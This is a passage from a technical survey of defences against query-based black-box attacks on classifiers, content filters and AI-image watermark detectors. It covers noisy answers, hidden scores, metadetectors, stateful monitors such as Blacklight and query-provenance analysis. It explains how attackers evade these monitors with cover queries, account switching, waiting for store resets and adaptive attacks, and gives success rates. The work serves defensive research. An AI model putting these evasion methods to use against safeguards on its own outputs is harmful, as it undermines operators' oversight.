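| True score | Chance that one query is blocked | Queries for a 99% reliable majority vote | Flags among them |
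|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 31% | about 30 | about 10 |
| 0.48 | 42% | about 210 | about 90 |
| 0.49 | 46% | about 850 | about 390 |

With the noise, each precise measurement takes many more queries and raises many more flags, although the search can still continue. The attacker also has to send the same input many times, which is easy to spot. An operator can prevent simple averaging by generating the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same answer. The attacker then has to average over slightly different inputs, which is less exact.

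This defence has a more serious problem when moved from image classification to a content filter, where the attacker succeeds if a prohibited image gets through once by luck. With the noise above, a prohibited image that scores 0.55 has a 31% chance of getting through on each attempt and a 67% chance of getting through at least once in three, so the attacker doesn't need to search at all. Generating the noise from the input does not fix this, because a trivial change to the image produces new noise.

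The operator could use only noise that raises the score, so that nothing above the threshold ever passes. But then all the harm falls on honest users whose uploads score just below it, because the noise gets some of those uploads blocked. The average loss of accuracy doesn't show how unevenly this harm is spread. Most people would notice nothing, while the film enthusiast with the war stills would find that the site accepted some and rejected others for no visible reason.

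Designers of watermark detectors have tried a cruder version. Quiring and colleagues describe a detector that returns arbitrary answers throughout a region around the boundary, which misleads an attacker searching for the boundary by bisection. They think this hinders simple attacks but may not stop better ones.

Suppose a filter randomly blocks half of all queries that score between 0.45 and 0.55. Repeating queries inside this band won't reveal where 0.5 is, because the answers contain no information about it. But the attacker can look for the lower edge of the band, below which the filter never blocks. An input inside the band would pass seven times in a row only once in 128 attempts, so seven passes suggest that the input is below the edge, while a single block shows that it isn't. This search takes several times as many queries as finding a fixed threshold at 0.5, and it ends at 0.45,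 so the final image is usually a little further from the original. The randomness also means that the filter blocks half of the harmless inputs in the band and lets through half of the prohibited ones.

Random answers may do less harm if they are limited to inputs that honest users rarely submit. Quiring and colleagues built a watermark detector that answered at random only when an image was unlike any ordinary variation of the original, such as a compressed or brightened copy. They tested it on 50 photographs against an established attack that begins with badly distorted images. At suitable settings, the watermark survived and the attacker's final images were visibly worse. If the detector accepted too wide a range of images as ordinary, the attack worked again. If the range was too narrow, more legitimate copies got random answers, and an attacker could start to exploit the edge of the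 range.

### A boundary that changes with every image

A more ambitious approach is to give the attacker accurate answers that don't help with the next attack. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) presents a watermark for AI-generated images that takes this approach.

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion gradually turns a long list of random numbers (16,384 in version 2.1) into a picture. Some watermarks set the signs of these numbers to match a secret code. The detector estimates the starting numbers from a picture and checks their signs. An attacker who knows this can remove the watermark with small changes by flipping the signs of the numbers closest to zero. An earlier defence applied a secret rotation to the whole list, which mixes the numbers so that the attacker cannot tell which changes would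 flip a sign.

Lee and Chang broke that defence using only yes-or-no answers. They added random noise to a watermarked example many times, kept the versions in which the detector no longer found a watermark, and used a statistical method to recover the rotation from what those versions had in common. The number of queries required is roughly the square of the list's length, or 268 million for 16,384 numbers. The attack took about 23 hours on five graphics processors, but an attacker needs to do it only once because the same rotation protects every image.

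Their replacement keeps the long-term rotation and adds a second one, new for each image, that affects half of the numbers. The other half carries a coded seed that lets the detector reconstruct the new rotation. The detector tolerates fewer errors in the half with the new rotation, so when noise destroys the watermark, that half almost always fails first. A "no" from the detector therefore depends on a rotation used for only one image and reveals almost nothing about the long-term secret. On Lee and Chang's scale from 0 to 1 for recovering a secret rotation, their attack scored at least 0.87 against the earlier defence and no more than 0.01 against the new one.

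Lee and Chang also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical attacker can do noticeably better than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong. But the proof assumes that the attacker submits all the queries in one batch, before seeing any answers or receiving the image whose watermark they want to remove. In an adversarial search, each answer guides the next query about the same image. Lee and Chang expect that an attacker who could adapt in this way could probably recover the long-term secret, given enough queries. They leave a defence to future work and suggest relying on rate limits and monitoring query histories for now.

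The method has little effect on honest users. The watermark does not noticeably reduce image quality, and detection takes an extra 0.2 seconds for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1.9 seconds for a larger model. The detector adds no noise to its answers, so an attacker has none to average away. But the method does not transfer easily to content filters. The operator of a watermark creates the images and can plant a different secret in each, while a filter classifies pictures and text that other people made and cannot change its definition of graphic violence from one upload to the next.

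### Who should see the scores?

Developers have good reasons to want more detail. A children's game and a film archive need different thresholds, and neither can choose one sensibly from a yes-or-no result. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks whether to allow an image that the classifier flagged with a score below 50%, and whether to be stricter about some categories than others. A reply urges OpenAI to publish the threshold behind each flag so that developers don't have to guess.

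People also need some detail to contest mistaken refusals. If a service tells a security researcher that it declined a request as a cyber risk, the researcher knows what to explain or change. Anthropic lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for a verification programme, and otherwise suggests editing the message and trying again. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that another Claude model will usually answer a refused request. This advice is reasonable for someone wrongly blocked, but it also means that honest users, like attackers, send short runs of similar requests after a refusal.

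The argument against disclosing scores is that they let an attacker see which changes bring an input closer to passing, and sometimes let the attacker work out the model itself. Quiring and colleagues describe an attack on BigML, an online machine learning service that returned a confidence score with each prediction. Researchers used the scores to tell which branch of a decision tree had produced each answer, which let them reconstruct the tree. Watermark researchers usually assume that a detector will return only yes or no, because it doesn't need to return more.

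Detailed scores are most dangerous where anyone can get them anonymously and in bulk, so the best compromise is probably to give them only to developers whom the provider can identify and hold to a query limit. End users would get a decision and a broad reason. The provider would still have to watch the developers' accounts for adversarial searches.

Hiding scores cannot end a search, because an attacker still learns from each refusal that the input was blocked. To prevent this, a service would have to respond identically to blocked and permitted inputs, which would make it useless to everyone. Anthropic instead charges for certain requests that its classifiers block before Claude produces any output, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". As of September 2026, this covers biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and frontier language model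 development, the categories in which its classifiers produce the fewest false positives. Other requests blocked at that stage are free.

Hiding scores also helps an operator detect the search. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker a full bit of information only if they consider both outcomes equally likely. If they are 99% sure that an input will pass, the answer gives them about 0.08 bit. Searches that rely on these answers therefore cluster near the threshold. An attacker who can see scores may learn just as much from inputs that score far below it, which look ordinary in the log.

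A service can round a score, add noise to it or withhold it from the response, and still log the exact value in its own records.

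## Does counting queries near the threshold reveal an attack?

The simplest way to use those records is to count how many of an account's queries score close to the threshold and raise an alarm when there are too many. Researchers first developed this idea for digital watermarks, where an attacker sends altered copies of a marked image or recording to a detector until it no longer finds the mark. This is called an oracle attack.

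*Are you threatening me?* (Barni, Comesana Alfaro and colleagues, 2014) proposed watching the queries sent to a detector. The detector still answers as before, while a second program, the metadetector, judges whether somebody is attacking it. Random answers near the boundary had not stopped such attacks, and neither had a jagged boundary, because attackers could follow its outer edge.

### The first metadetectors

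In *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (2017), Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test on a batch of queries. Under the null hypothesis, honest users sent the whole batch, which mixes marked and unmarked queries. Under the alternative, the batch comes from an attack. The operator limits the false alarm rate for honest batches, and the test is designed to catch as many attacks as possible within that limit.

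The metadetector has two versions. The closeness-to-the-boundary version assumes only that an attacker has to send a number of queries near the decision boundary. The line-search version makes the stronger assumption that the attacker blends a marked image with an unmarked one in varying proportions, as bisection does, so that the queries lie on a straight line between the two. Barni and colleagues report that either version can detect an attack from a few queries.

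A calculation with a simple watermark shows why so few can be enough. In the scheme that Tondi and colleagues use, an image is a list of L numbers, and the mark adds or subtracts a small amount γ at each one according to a secret pattern. The detector multiplies each number by the pattern's value there and adds up the results to get a score. Unmarked images score around 0 and marked ones around γ²L. If each number naturally varies with a standard deviation of σ, a threshold halfway between the two groups is

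γ√L / 2σ

standard deviations away from the centre of each. With 20,000 numbers and a mark a tenth as strong as the natural variation, that comes to about 7. An honest query would then score within two standard deviations of the threshold about once in five million times. Bisection between a marked and an unmarked image enters that band at about the third query and stays there. Real honest queries come somewhat closer to the threshold than this, because compressing or cropping a marked image weakens the mark.

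The designer of a watermark can leave a wide gap between the scores of marked and unmarked content by making the mark stronger. The operator of a content filter can't create such a gap, because people upload stills from war films that score 0.89. Counting queries near the threshold may therefore take many more queries to reveal an attack on a filter than the three or four needed on a watermark detector.

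The most impressive figures in the 2017 paper are for the line-search version. It compares how well the two hypotheses explain the batch:

Λ = log(probability of the batch under the best-fitting attack) − log(probability under the best-fitting honest use)

The detector raises an alarm when Λ reaches a set level. In simulations with signals of 20,000 numbers, three queries were enough to reduce the chance of missing an attack to about 10⁻⁵⁰, with the false positive rate per batch capped at about 10⁻²⁰. Unrelated images almost never fall on a single line in so many dimensions, so a third query that blends the first two reveals an attack.

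Probabilities that small apply only under the simulations' assumptions that the numbers in a signal are independent and follow a normal distribution, which Tondi and colleagues say is far from true of real images. An innocent user could also produce queries that lie on a line by uploading frames from a cross-fade between two photographs.

In a test on real photographs, each batch held four attack queries and four honest ones. The test's results for attack batches and honest batches overlapped a good deal. On a scale where 0 means the two sets of results are identical and 0.69 means they don't overlap, one practical version of the test scored 0.15 for 16-by-16-pixel blocks and 0.26 for 64-by-64 blocks. The researchers chose small blocks partly to make the overlap visible, and whole images should produce less of it.

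### Mixing in honest queries

An attacker who suspects that someone is counting can mix the useful queries with harmless ones, which Tondi and colleagues call dummies. Even without dummies, the same problem arises when a metadetector monitors a service that one attacker shares with many honest users.

Dummies make the line-search test much harder to compute, because the defender no longer knows which queries to compare. Testing every subset of a batch of 50 queries would take 892 years at a million calculations a second. Tondi and colleagues used shortcuts based on how strongly the queries in a batch correlate with one another. In a simulation with signals of 400 numbers, these shortcuts could pick out three aligned queries among 297 dummies.

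A test based on closeness to the boundary handles dummy queries less well than a line-search test. For its detection to become certain as the signal's length tends to infinity, the number of attack queries must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of that length. An idealised line-search test needs only three aligned queries at any length. The logarithmic condition is mild, since the logarithm only doubles between a signal of a thousand numbers and one of a million. However, it gives only a rate of growth, so an operator cannot use it to work out how many queries to wait for.

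In exchange, the closeness test covers more kinds of attack. For example, most of HopSkipJump's queries are close to the boundary but do not lie on a common line.

Both tests depend on batch size. If the batch is too large, the attack may succeed before the batch is complete, but if it is too small, an attacker can spread the useful queries so thinly that no batch contains enough of them to trigger either test. The defender has to choose the size without knowing how many dummy queries the attacker will send.

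### Security margins around a decision tree

Quiring, Arp and Rieck carried the closeness test over to machine learning in *Forgotten Siblings*, the final version of *Fraternal Twins*. They used it to protect decision trees from the kind of copying that researchers had done on BigML. A decision tree applies a series of checks to an input, such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 11%, and each path through the checks ends in a leaf that gives the prediction. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of possible inputs. To copy the tree, the attacker finds the edges of each box by bisecting along one feature at a time, holding the others fixed, and searches any new leaves this reveals.

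The defence places a strip, called the security margin, along the edges of each box. Quiring and colleagues set its width separately for each leaf and feature. They estimate how the tree's training data are spread along the feature and let the margin cover the part near the edge where data are rare, so the margin is narrower when many training examples lie near the edge. This lets the operator control how often honest queries land in the margin.

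The monitor calculates the share of each leaf's queries that fall in its margin, averages those shares across all leaves, and raises an alarm when the average passes 0.3. Averaging makes it harder to hide an attack behind one repeated harmless query. If every leaf of a ten-leaf tree has a share of 0.6, flooding one leaf with harmless queries lowers the average only to 0.54.

Quiring and colleagues trained decision trees on half of each of five small datasets and used the other half to simulate an honest user. The honest user's average never rose above 0.2. They then ran the copying attack, first without a defence and then with a monitor that cut off access when the alarm went off. In a third test, the attacker sent 40 cover queries, filled with random values, for every real query.

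| Dataset | Average number of leaves | Queries to copy the whole tree, no defence | Queries before the monitor blocked access | Leaves copied by then | Leaves copied with 40 cover queries per attack query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 48% |
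| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 11% |

The monitor worked well against the ordinary attack on all five trees. When the attacker added cover queries, it copied the smallest tree completely and almost half of two others, but gained nothing on the remaining two. Random values make poor cover because the attacker doesn't know where the margins are. Many of the random queries probably fell inside the margins, since real data are rare there.

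Realistic cover queries work much better. When the attacker had half of the training data and used it for the 40 cover queries, the monitor failed to protect any of the five trees. With only a tenth of the data, the attacker copied between 29% and 76% of the leaves. The number of cover queries also matters, since an attacker with half of the data who sent only one cover query per attack query copied no more than 30% of any tree.

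A content filter is easier to fool because anyone can easily find ordinary photographs to upload as realistic cover. A filter for one kind of content also has just one threshold, so the attacker has to keep only one average low instead of one for every leaf.

The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. It included only 25 honest sequences, from five datasets with five repetitions each. Even if these were fully independent, seeing no false alarms among them would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 11% per sequence. The simulated user also sent data much like the training data. An honest winemaker who checks many similar wines on the border between two grades might look like an attacker.

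### Counting near-ties between classes

A tree's boxes have edges that are easy to draw, but the boundary of a neural network is far too complicated for that. Boundary Detection, which Lee and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Xiu-Chuan Li and co-workers, relies on near-ties instead: a query is close to the boundary if its two highest class probabilities are about equal. It flags an account that sends a large number of such queries. (Lee and colleagues cite the same 2022 paper for an attack that evades *Blacklight*.)

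A query counts if the classifier gives the image a 47% probability of being a dalmatian and 45% of being a cat, but not if the figures are 90% and 4%. The largest gap that the operator accepts as "about equal" is equivalent to the width of a margin.

With hundreds of classes, the top two scores can also be nearly tied because both are low. A harmless photograph of a cluttered room might get 9% for "desk" and 8% for "bookcase", with the rest spread over other classes. By this measure, it is as close to a boundary as the image between a dalmatian and a cat. Someone who uploads many such photographs would build up a suspicious record without attempting an attack.

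### A worked example

The trade-offs are easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that harmless queries land in a filter's near-threshold margin 2% of the time and attack queries 40% of the time. The monitor looks at 20 queries from one account and flags the account if four or more of them land in the margin. If each query lands there independently of the others, the probability of exactly k hits follows the binomial formula

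P(k) = [20! / (k! × (20 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the chance that a single query hits. Adding up the results for four hits or more gives 0.06% when p is 2% and 98% when p is 40%. The monitor therefore wrongly flags about one harmless account in 1,700 and misses about one attacker in 60. An attacker reaches the fourth hit after ten queries on average.

Now suppose that nine harmless queries accompany each attack query, in random order. The account's overall chance of a hit falls to

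0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

and the monitor catches only about 3% of attackers. If the attacker spaces the queries evenly, with exactly two attack queries in every 20, it catches about 1%. Each hit has become much weaker evidence. In the first case, a hit was 20 times as likely to come from an attacker's account as from a harmless one, but now it is only 2.9 times as likely. Lowering the alarm to three hits would raise the share caught to 11%, but would also flag 0.7% of harmless accounts, almost twelve times as many as before.

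A longer record helps far more. Over 500 queries, an alarm at 22 hits still flags 0.06% of harmless accounts and catches about 93% of attackers who mix in harmless queries. By that point, such an attacker has sent about 50 attack queries. This is too late to stop an attack like the one Eykholt and colleagues ran, whose undetected successes took an average of 12 queries, but it is early in a search that takes thousands.

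Extending the record works only if the 2% figure is right for the account. A film enthusiast whose uploads land in the margin 5.8% of the time has the same chance of triggering an alarm as the attacker in this example, and a longer record raises that chance. An operator could reduce the problem by comparing each account with others of the same kind, such as other film archives.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. People often upload several shots of the same scene, and these tend to get similar scores. Suppose a harmless user's 20 uploads are five sets of four near-identical photographs, and either all four in a set land in the margin or none do. Each photograph still has a 2% chance of landing there, but one set in the margin is now enough to trigger an alarm. The chance of at least one such set is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, which is 160 times the rate from the binomial formula.

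Widening the margin catches more queries from both the attacker and harmless users. If the margin grew until 10% of harmless queries landed in it, an alarm at four hits would flag 13% of harmless accounts, so the operator would have to require more hits. The table below compares three invented margins, each with the lowest alarm level that flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless accounts over 20 queries.

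| Margin | Harmless queries inside | Attack queries inside | Hits needed for an alarm | Harmless accounts flagged | Attackers caught | Attackers caught with nine harmless queries per attack query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5% | 20% | 3 | 0.01% | 79% | 1.2% |
| Medium | 2% | 40% | 4 | 0.06% | 98% | 2.6% |
| Wide | 10% | 70% | 8 | 0.04% | 99.9% | 0.9% |

The wide margin works best against an attacker who makes no effort to hide. The medium margin works best against one who mixes in harmless queries, though none of the three works well in that case. The best width for a real filter depends on how quickly harmless queries become common as the margin grows, which the operator can measure from its own logs. The share of attack queries that would fall inside the margin is harder to measure because it depends on the attack.

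### Is the alarm too late?

Lee and colleagues object to Boundary Detection on the grounds that an attacker near the boundary is already close to success. They add that such an attacker could switch to other accounts or a substitute model. They propose examining the order of the scores, which they expect to give an earlier sign of an attack. Their experiments compare that method with *Blacklight* but not with Boundary Detection, so their objection rests on reasoning rather than a measured delay in detection.

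An attacker can work near the boundary for some time without succeeding, as account D's search showed. HopSkipJump reaches the boundary with its first bisection. Lee and colleagues estimate that, with no defence in place, producing a successful image takes about 20,000 to 24,000 queries with HopSkipJump and 30,000 to 35,000 with the Boundary Attack. An alarm after the first hundred queries would come less than 1% of the way through either attack.

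The two-feature filter shows the same result on a small scale. If its operator had watched for scores from 0.45 to 0.55, the ten-query bisection would have produced its fourth score in that range on query 7. At that point, the attacker was still measuring the first feature and had learned nothing about the second.

The objection remains strong for a downward search like account A's, or when the attacker will accept one of HopSkipJump's rougher early images.

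An attacker can avoid the count entirely by switching to a substitute model. Switching accounts also helps, because the count restarts on each new one. If the alarm goes off at four near-threshold queries, an attacker could send three from each account without triggering it. A search of 20,000 such queries would then take about 6,700 accounts.

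## How can a service tell which queries belong to one search?

A near-threshold score is weak evidence by itself, because harmless inputs produce so many of them. Suppose a photo site receives a million harmless uploads a day and 2% of them, or 20,000, score close to the threshold. A search of 250 queries, 100 of which score close to the threshold, would raise that number by half a percent, which nobody would notice. If the site could pick out those 250 queries, it would find that 40% of them scored close to the threshold.

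Grouping queries by account fails if the attacker keeps switching accounts. The service can instead group them by content, because an attacker who wants to get a particular image through has to keep sending versions of that image, whichever account they use.

### Comparing each query with the account's own history

The monitor that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019 compares content, but only within an account. Chen and colleagues process each new image in four steps:

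1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The monitor measures the distance from this list to every list already stored for the account, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average falls below a cut-off, the monitor raises an alarm. The service cancels the account and can delete its history.
4. Otherwise the new list joins the history.

An attacker could easily defeat a direct comparison of pixels, because a slight rotation changes almost every pixel. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to give similar lists of numbers to an image and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies, and dissimilar lists to different images. They set the cut-off so that 0.1% of the training images, sent in random order, would raise an alarm.

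Averaging over more neighbours allows a more generous cut-off at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to make the queries more varied. The gain levels off at about 50 neighbours, but a monitor that uses 50 can't raise an alarm until an account has 50 queries on record.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the Boundary Attack always succeeded eventually, but it set off an average of 288 alarms per image. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would need about 200 accounts for each successful image. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues set off an average of 6,377 alarms per image. Both averages equal one alarm for every 51 queries, the fastest rate the detector's design allows.

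The researchers then disguised the queries by altering each image before sending it, hoping to make it look unlike earlier queries without changing the classifier's answer. With small changes in brightness, one attack succeeded on 55% of images but set off 264 alarms on average. The best disguise used a neural network trained to make copies that differ greatly in their pixels but keep their class. It succeeded on 76% of images with 97 alarms each, or one for every 138 queries. Against a monitor that compared raw pixels, the same disguise set off only 12 alarms.

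Whether 97 accounts is a lot depends on how easily an attacker can get them. An attacker with only one account could wait for the history to expire each time an alarm was near, which would take over a year if the service kept queries for 100 hours. But *Blacklight* cites studies in which attackers commonly controlled large numbers of fake accounts, and its defense is designed for attackers who can always get another.

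### One store for all users

Comparing each image with everyone's recent images, as *Blacklight* does, would be too slow with raw pixels: on the researchers' server, checking one ImageNet-sized image against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. *Blacklight* reduces each image to a short fingerprint instead:

1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values out in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which makes 3,053 overlapping runs.
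3. Combine each run with a secret value and apply a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking number. The same run always gives the same number, but working backwards from the number to the run is impractical.
4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
5. Flag the image if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any one stored image.

Changing a single pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so the fingerprint hardly changes. Even changing a tenth of the runs would leave about 45 of the 50 hashes unchanged. The attacker doesn't know the secret value, so they can't tell which parts of the image the fingerprint depends on. Fingerprints for a million images take about 2 gigabytes, and searching 100,000 of them takes a few milliseconds.

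In tests with five attacks on four image collections, *Blacklight* detected every attack before it succeeded. Detection took an average of two to seven queries, except for the Boundary Attack, which took 19 to 48. Fewer than 0.1% of harmless test images were flagged. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Under the same conditions, the monitor of Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. The low flag rate is largely a result of the design, because the monitor clears its stored queries after each alarm and needs 50 more before it can raise another, so it can flag at most one query in 51. The comparison also assumes that new accounts are free, which is fair for a service with open sign-up but harsh for one that asks for a credit card.

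If the user behind account A on the photo site had spread the uploads over six accounts, *Blacklight* would probably still have matched the slightly altered copies. It might have missed the blurred version, because a heavy blur changes nearly every run of pixels.

The query store can't grow forever, so *Blacklight* empties it every day or two. An attacker could stop at each refusal and resume after the next reset, but with daily resets even the fastest of the five attacks would take about three years.

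### Adaptive attacks

An attacker can learn from every refusal or ban that the latest query was too much like an earlier one. Chen and colleagues anticipated this. They calculated that an attacker could extract about 5.6 bits per cancelled account, and suggested delaying each ban so that nobody could tell which query had caused it. An attacker can get this information more easily from a service that refuses single queries, because the attacker learns whether each query was flagged and keeps the account.

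Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six standard attacks to exploit such responses. *Blacklight* had stopped the standard versions every time, but the best adaptive version succeeded against it on 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 100% of images from two larger collections. At least one adaptive attack also succeeded almost every time against each of three other defences: the monitor of Chen and colleagues, a fingerprinting method called PIHA, and a monitor for a malware classifier. The queries would cost $1 to $18 at commercial prices. Some adaptive attacks were less successful in some settings. The adaptive Boundary Attack, for example, beat *Blacklight* on only 38% of ImageNet photographs.

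These rates show how often attackers got past a service that refused flagged queries, not whether the monitor gave any warning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of adaptive attacks in *AdvQDet* and recorded when the first alarm came. Against the adaptive HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, *Blacklight* raised its first alarm after about seven queries on average, but refusing individual queries wasn't enough, and the attack still succeeded every time. For an adaptive version of the score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the first alarm came much later, after about 600 queries.

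### Whole histories and learned similarity

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the earlier monitors failed because they judged each query only by its closest match. An attacker could evade them by keeping every query slightly too different from all the others. The paper's monitor links each new query to the earlier ones it most resembles and examines the resulting network. A search tries many variants of one image, then moves to a new image and does the same, so its network grows like a branching tree. Harmless queries mostly form scattered, accidental links. A statistical filter discards most of the harmless groups, and a neural network classifies the remaining groups by their shape.

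With this monitor in place, the 2023 adaptive attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% against *Blacklight* and 87.72% against PIHA. The false positive rate was 0.04%.

Wang and colleagues kept the single closest match and improved the measure of similarity. They further trained CLIP, a widely used image model, to give all altered copies of an image nearly the same list of numbers, including copies altered to fool the model. The detector raises an alarm when a query closely matches a stored image from any user. Across seven attacks and five image collections, it caught 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. None of the 2023 adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

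Wang and colleagues suggest that, instead of refusing a flagged query, the detector can repeat the answer that the matching image received, so that the attacker learns nothing new. This works for a classifier that names objects, but it would be dangerous in a content filter. On the photo site, account A's blurred upload passed at 0.89, and a clearer copy might then be allowed through as well. A filter could safely reuse an old answer only if that answer was a block.

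Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) retested both designs in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, along with a third that tracks how queries change from one to the next. The third design failed against an ordinary attack for 99.8% of images. The table shows their results for the other two beside the 2023 results for the older monitors.

| Defence | Whose queries it compares | What raises an alarm | Best later attack, at the usual limit on changes to the image |
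|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One account's | The 50 nearest stored queries are close on average | Almost 100% |
| *Blacklight* | Everyone's | More than half the fingerprint matches one stored image | 99–100% |
| Li and colleagues | Everyone's | Links to earlier queries form a pattern typical of attacks | 67.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Everyone's | One stored image is very close by a learned measure | 39% |

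The last two figures rose to 96% and 75.5% with a looser limit on how much the image could change. All four newer results count repeated attempts, up to 22 per image, on the assumption that the service empties its store from time to time. If it emptied it once a day, the ten attempts behind the 39% would take well over a week.

The original claims and the retest differ partly because the researchers measured changes to the image differently. Li and colleagues had mostly tested attacks that limit the ℓ2 distance. Ali and colleagues found that one ordinary attack succeeded 1% of the time under an ℓ2 limit, but 32.5% of the time when the limit applied to the largest change in any pixel value.

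That ordinary attack succeeded on about a third of images even though the monitor flagged 98% of its queries. The same monitor flagged only about 3% of the quietest attack's queries, but that is still about 20 alarms over a full run of 700 queries. At the 0.04% rate that Li and colleagues report, 700 harmless queries would produce fewer than one alarm. The two rates come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, the alarms would have given an operator ample reason to suspect an attack and do more than refuse the flagged queries.

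### Too loose or too strict

*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes a basic trade-off in all these designs between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms. Designers usually manage it by choosing a similarity measure and a cut-off that happen to work well in tests.

*Blacklight* detected only 40% of Boundary Attacks when attackers were allowed to change images four times as much as usual. Requiring more than 15 matching hashes instead of more than 25 raised this to 95%, though detection of HopSkipJump stayed at 40%. The false positive rate on test images rose from 0.0% to 0.74%, which would mean 7,400 false alarms a day on a site with a million daily uploads.

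The real number could be much higher, because test collections consist mostly of unrelated pictures, while people upload several shots of the same thing, such as a birthday cake. Lee and colleagues point out that any monitor that relies on similarity could flag a run of stills from a security camera as an attack. Ali and colleagues tested the detector of Wang and colleagues on traffic signs. At the stricter of two settings, which Wang and colleagues had used for these images, the detector matched 73% of the signs for a speed limit of 80 to a sign of another kind, but only 0.5% of stop signs.

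A shared store adds a problem that separate account histories mostly avoid. When thousands of people repost a popular picture, each in a slightly different size or compression, every copy matches the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues' monitor would ignore these copies unless one person posted dozens.

A strict rule misses searches whose queries are far enough apart. Lee and colleagues built a simple attack that evaded *Blacklight* by exploiting the difference between its quick fingerprint comparison and a full comparison of the images, and it needed far fewer queries than the 2023 attacks. No similarity rule helps against someone who doesn't care which image gets through. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier was 92% accurate, so a person sending unrelated photographs would find one it got wrong after about 13 attempts. This is a serious gap for a content filter, because an attacker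 with a large collection of prohibited pictures may be satisfied if any of them gets through.

Randomly cropping incoming images eased the conflict somewhat. When Ali and colleagues added this step to Wang and colleagues' detector, the best attack's success rate fell from 75.5% to 49%.

A service could also use the classifier's scores, which none of the monitors in the table does. Stills from a camera over a car park would all match one another, as would the versions of account A's photograph, but the stills would score around 0.02 and the versions around 0.9. The service could therefore group queries with a loose similarity rule and use the scores to decide which groups deserve attention.

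Suppose a loose rule picks out 95% of searches and 5% of harmless groups of uploads. A check on the scores then keeps 90% of the searches and 4% of the harmless groups that the rule picked out. Together, the rule and the check catch 85.5% of all searches and flag 0.2% of all harmless groups. Lee and colleagues use a two-phase detector of this kind, in which the second phase examines the order of the scores.

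Combining the two checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Both would wrongly flag a film enthusiast who uploads twenty consecutive frames from one battle scene, because the frames are nearly identical and all score just under the threshold.

### When the service cannot read the queries

Every method of grouping queries by content requires the service to read what people send, though the service doesn't have to store all of it. Chen and colleagues keep 256 numbers in place of each picture, partly for privacy, and *Blacklight* keeps only hashes, but both methods need the full image when it arrives.

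*VOW* (Luan, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a watermark detector that lets organisations check confidential documents for AI-written passages without revealing the text to the detection service. The watermark makes a language model favour certain tokens, which a secret key selects based on the tokens just before them. The user scrambles each short sequence of tokens in a document and sends it to the service, which applies its key without being able to read the sequence. The user then unscrambles the replies and counts the favoured tokens. Because the service sees neither the input nor the final score, it can't compare queries or watch for scores near the threshold. Luan and colleagues acknowledge a "tension between input privacy and content-aware oracle monitoring".

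They also show that an attacker without the key can use such a detector to assemble a text that passes as watermarked, by testing candidate tokens one at a time. All 1,000 of their test texts passed, and a text with 300 sequences to check took about 450 queries.

The service can still see which account sent each request, when, and how many sequences it contained. An honest user can check all 300 sequences in one request, while the attacker has to wait for each answer before choosing the next token. About 450 small requests in a row from one account would stand out. If the attacker spread them over 450 accounts, the service would have no content to link them by.

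## Does the order of the scores reveal a search earlier?

A monitor that counts near-threshold scores ignores their order, which Lee and colleagues treat as evidence. An attacker chooses queries based on earlier results, usually by slightly changing an image that looked promising, so each score tends to be related to the ones before it. This relationship can appear long before the search reaches the threshold. On the photo site, account D's first three uploads scored 0.03, 0.35 and 0.71, all well below 0.9 but already rising.

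Harmless images, such as frames from a security camera, can resemble one another just as closely. But nobody picks a frame based on the previous frame's score, so Lee and colleagues expect those scores to vary without a pattern.

### Grouping the queries, then testing their order

Their detector starts by grouping similar images. Like *Blacklight*, it compares short runs of rounded pixel values, but it rounds more coarsely and partly at random. This makes it harder for an attacker to find changes that break a match. This looser matching picks up more searches but also more harmless groups, so a test of the scores' order then has to remove the extra false alarms.

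The order test begins once a group holds 15 queries. The detector notes which class the classifier gave the first image, say "dalmatian", and lists the probability of "dalmatian" for every image in the group, in order of arrival. (A filter with a single score could use that score directly.) It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series are correlated with earlier ones:

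Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed from k = 1 to h

Here n is the number of scores, k is the lag (how many places apart two scores are) and h is the longest lag included. The autocorrelation at lag k is

ρₖ = Σ (sₜ − s̄)(sₜ₋ₖ − s̄) / Σ (sₜ − s̄)²

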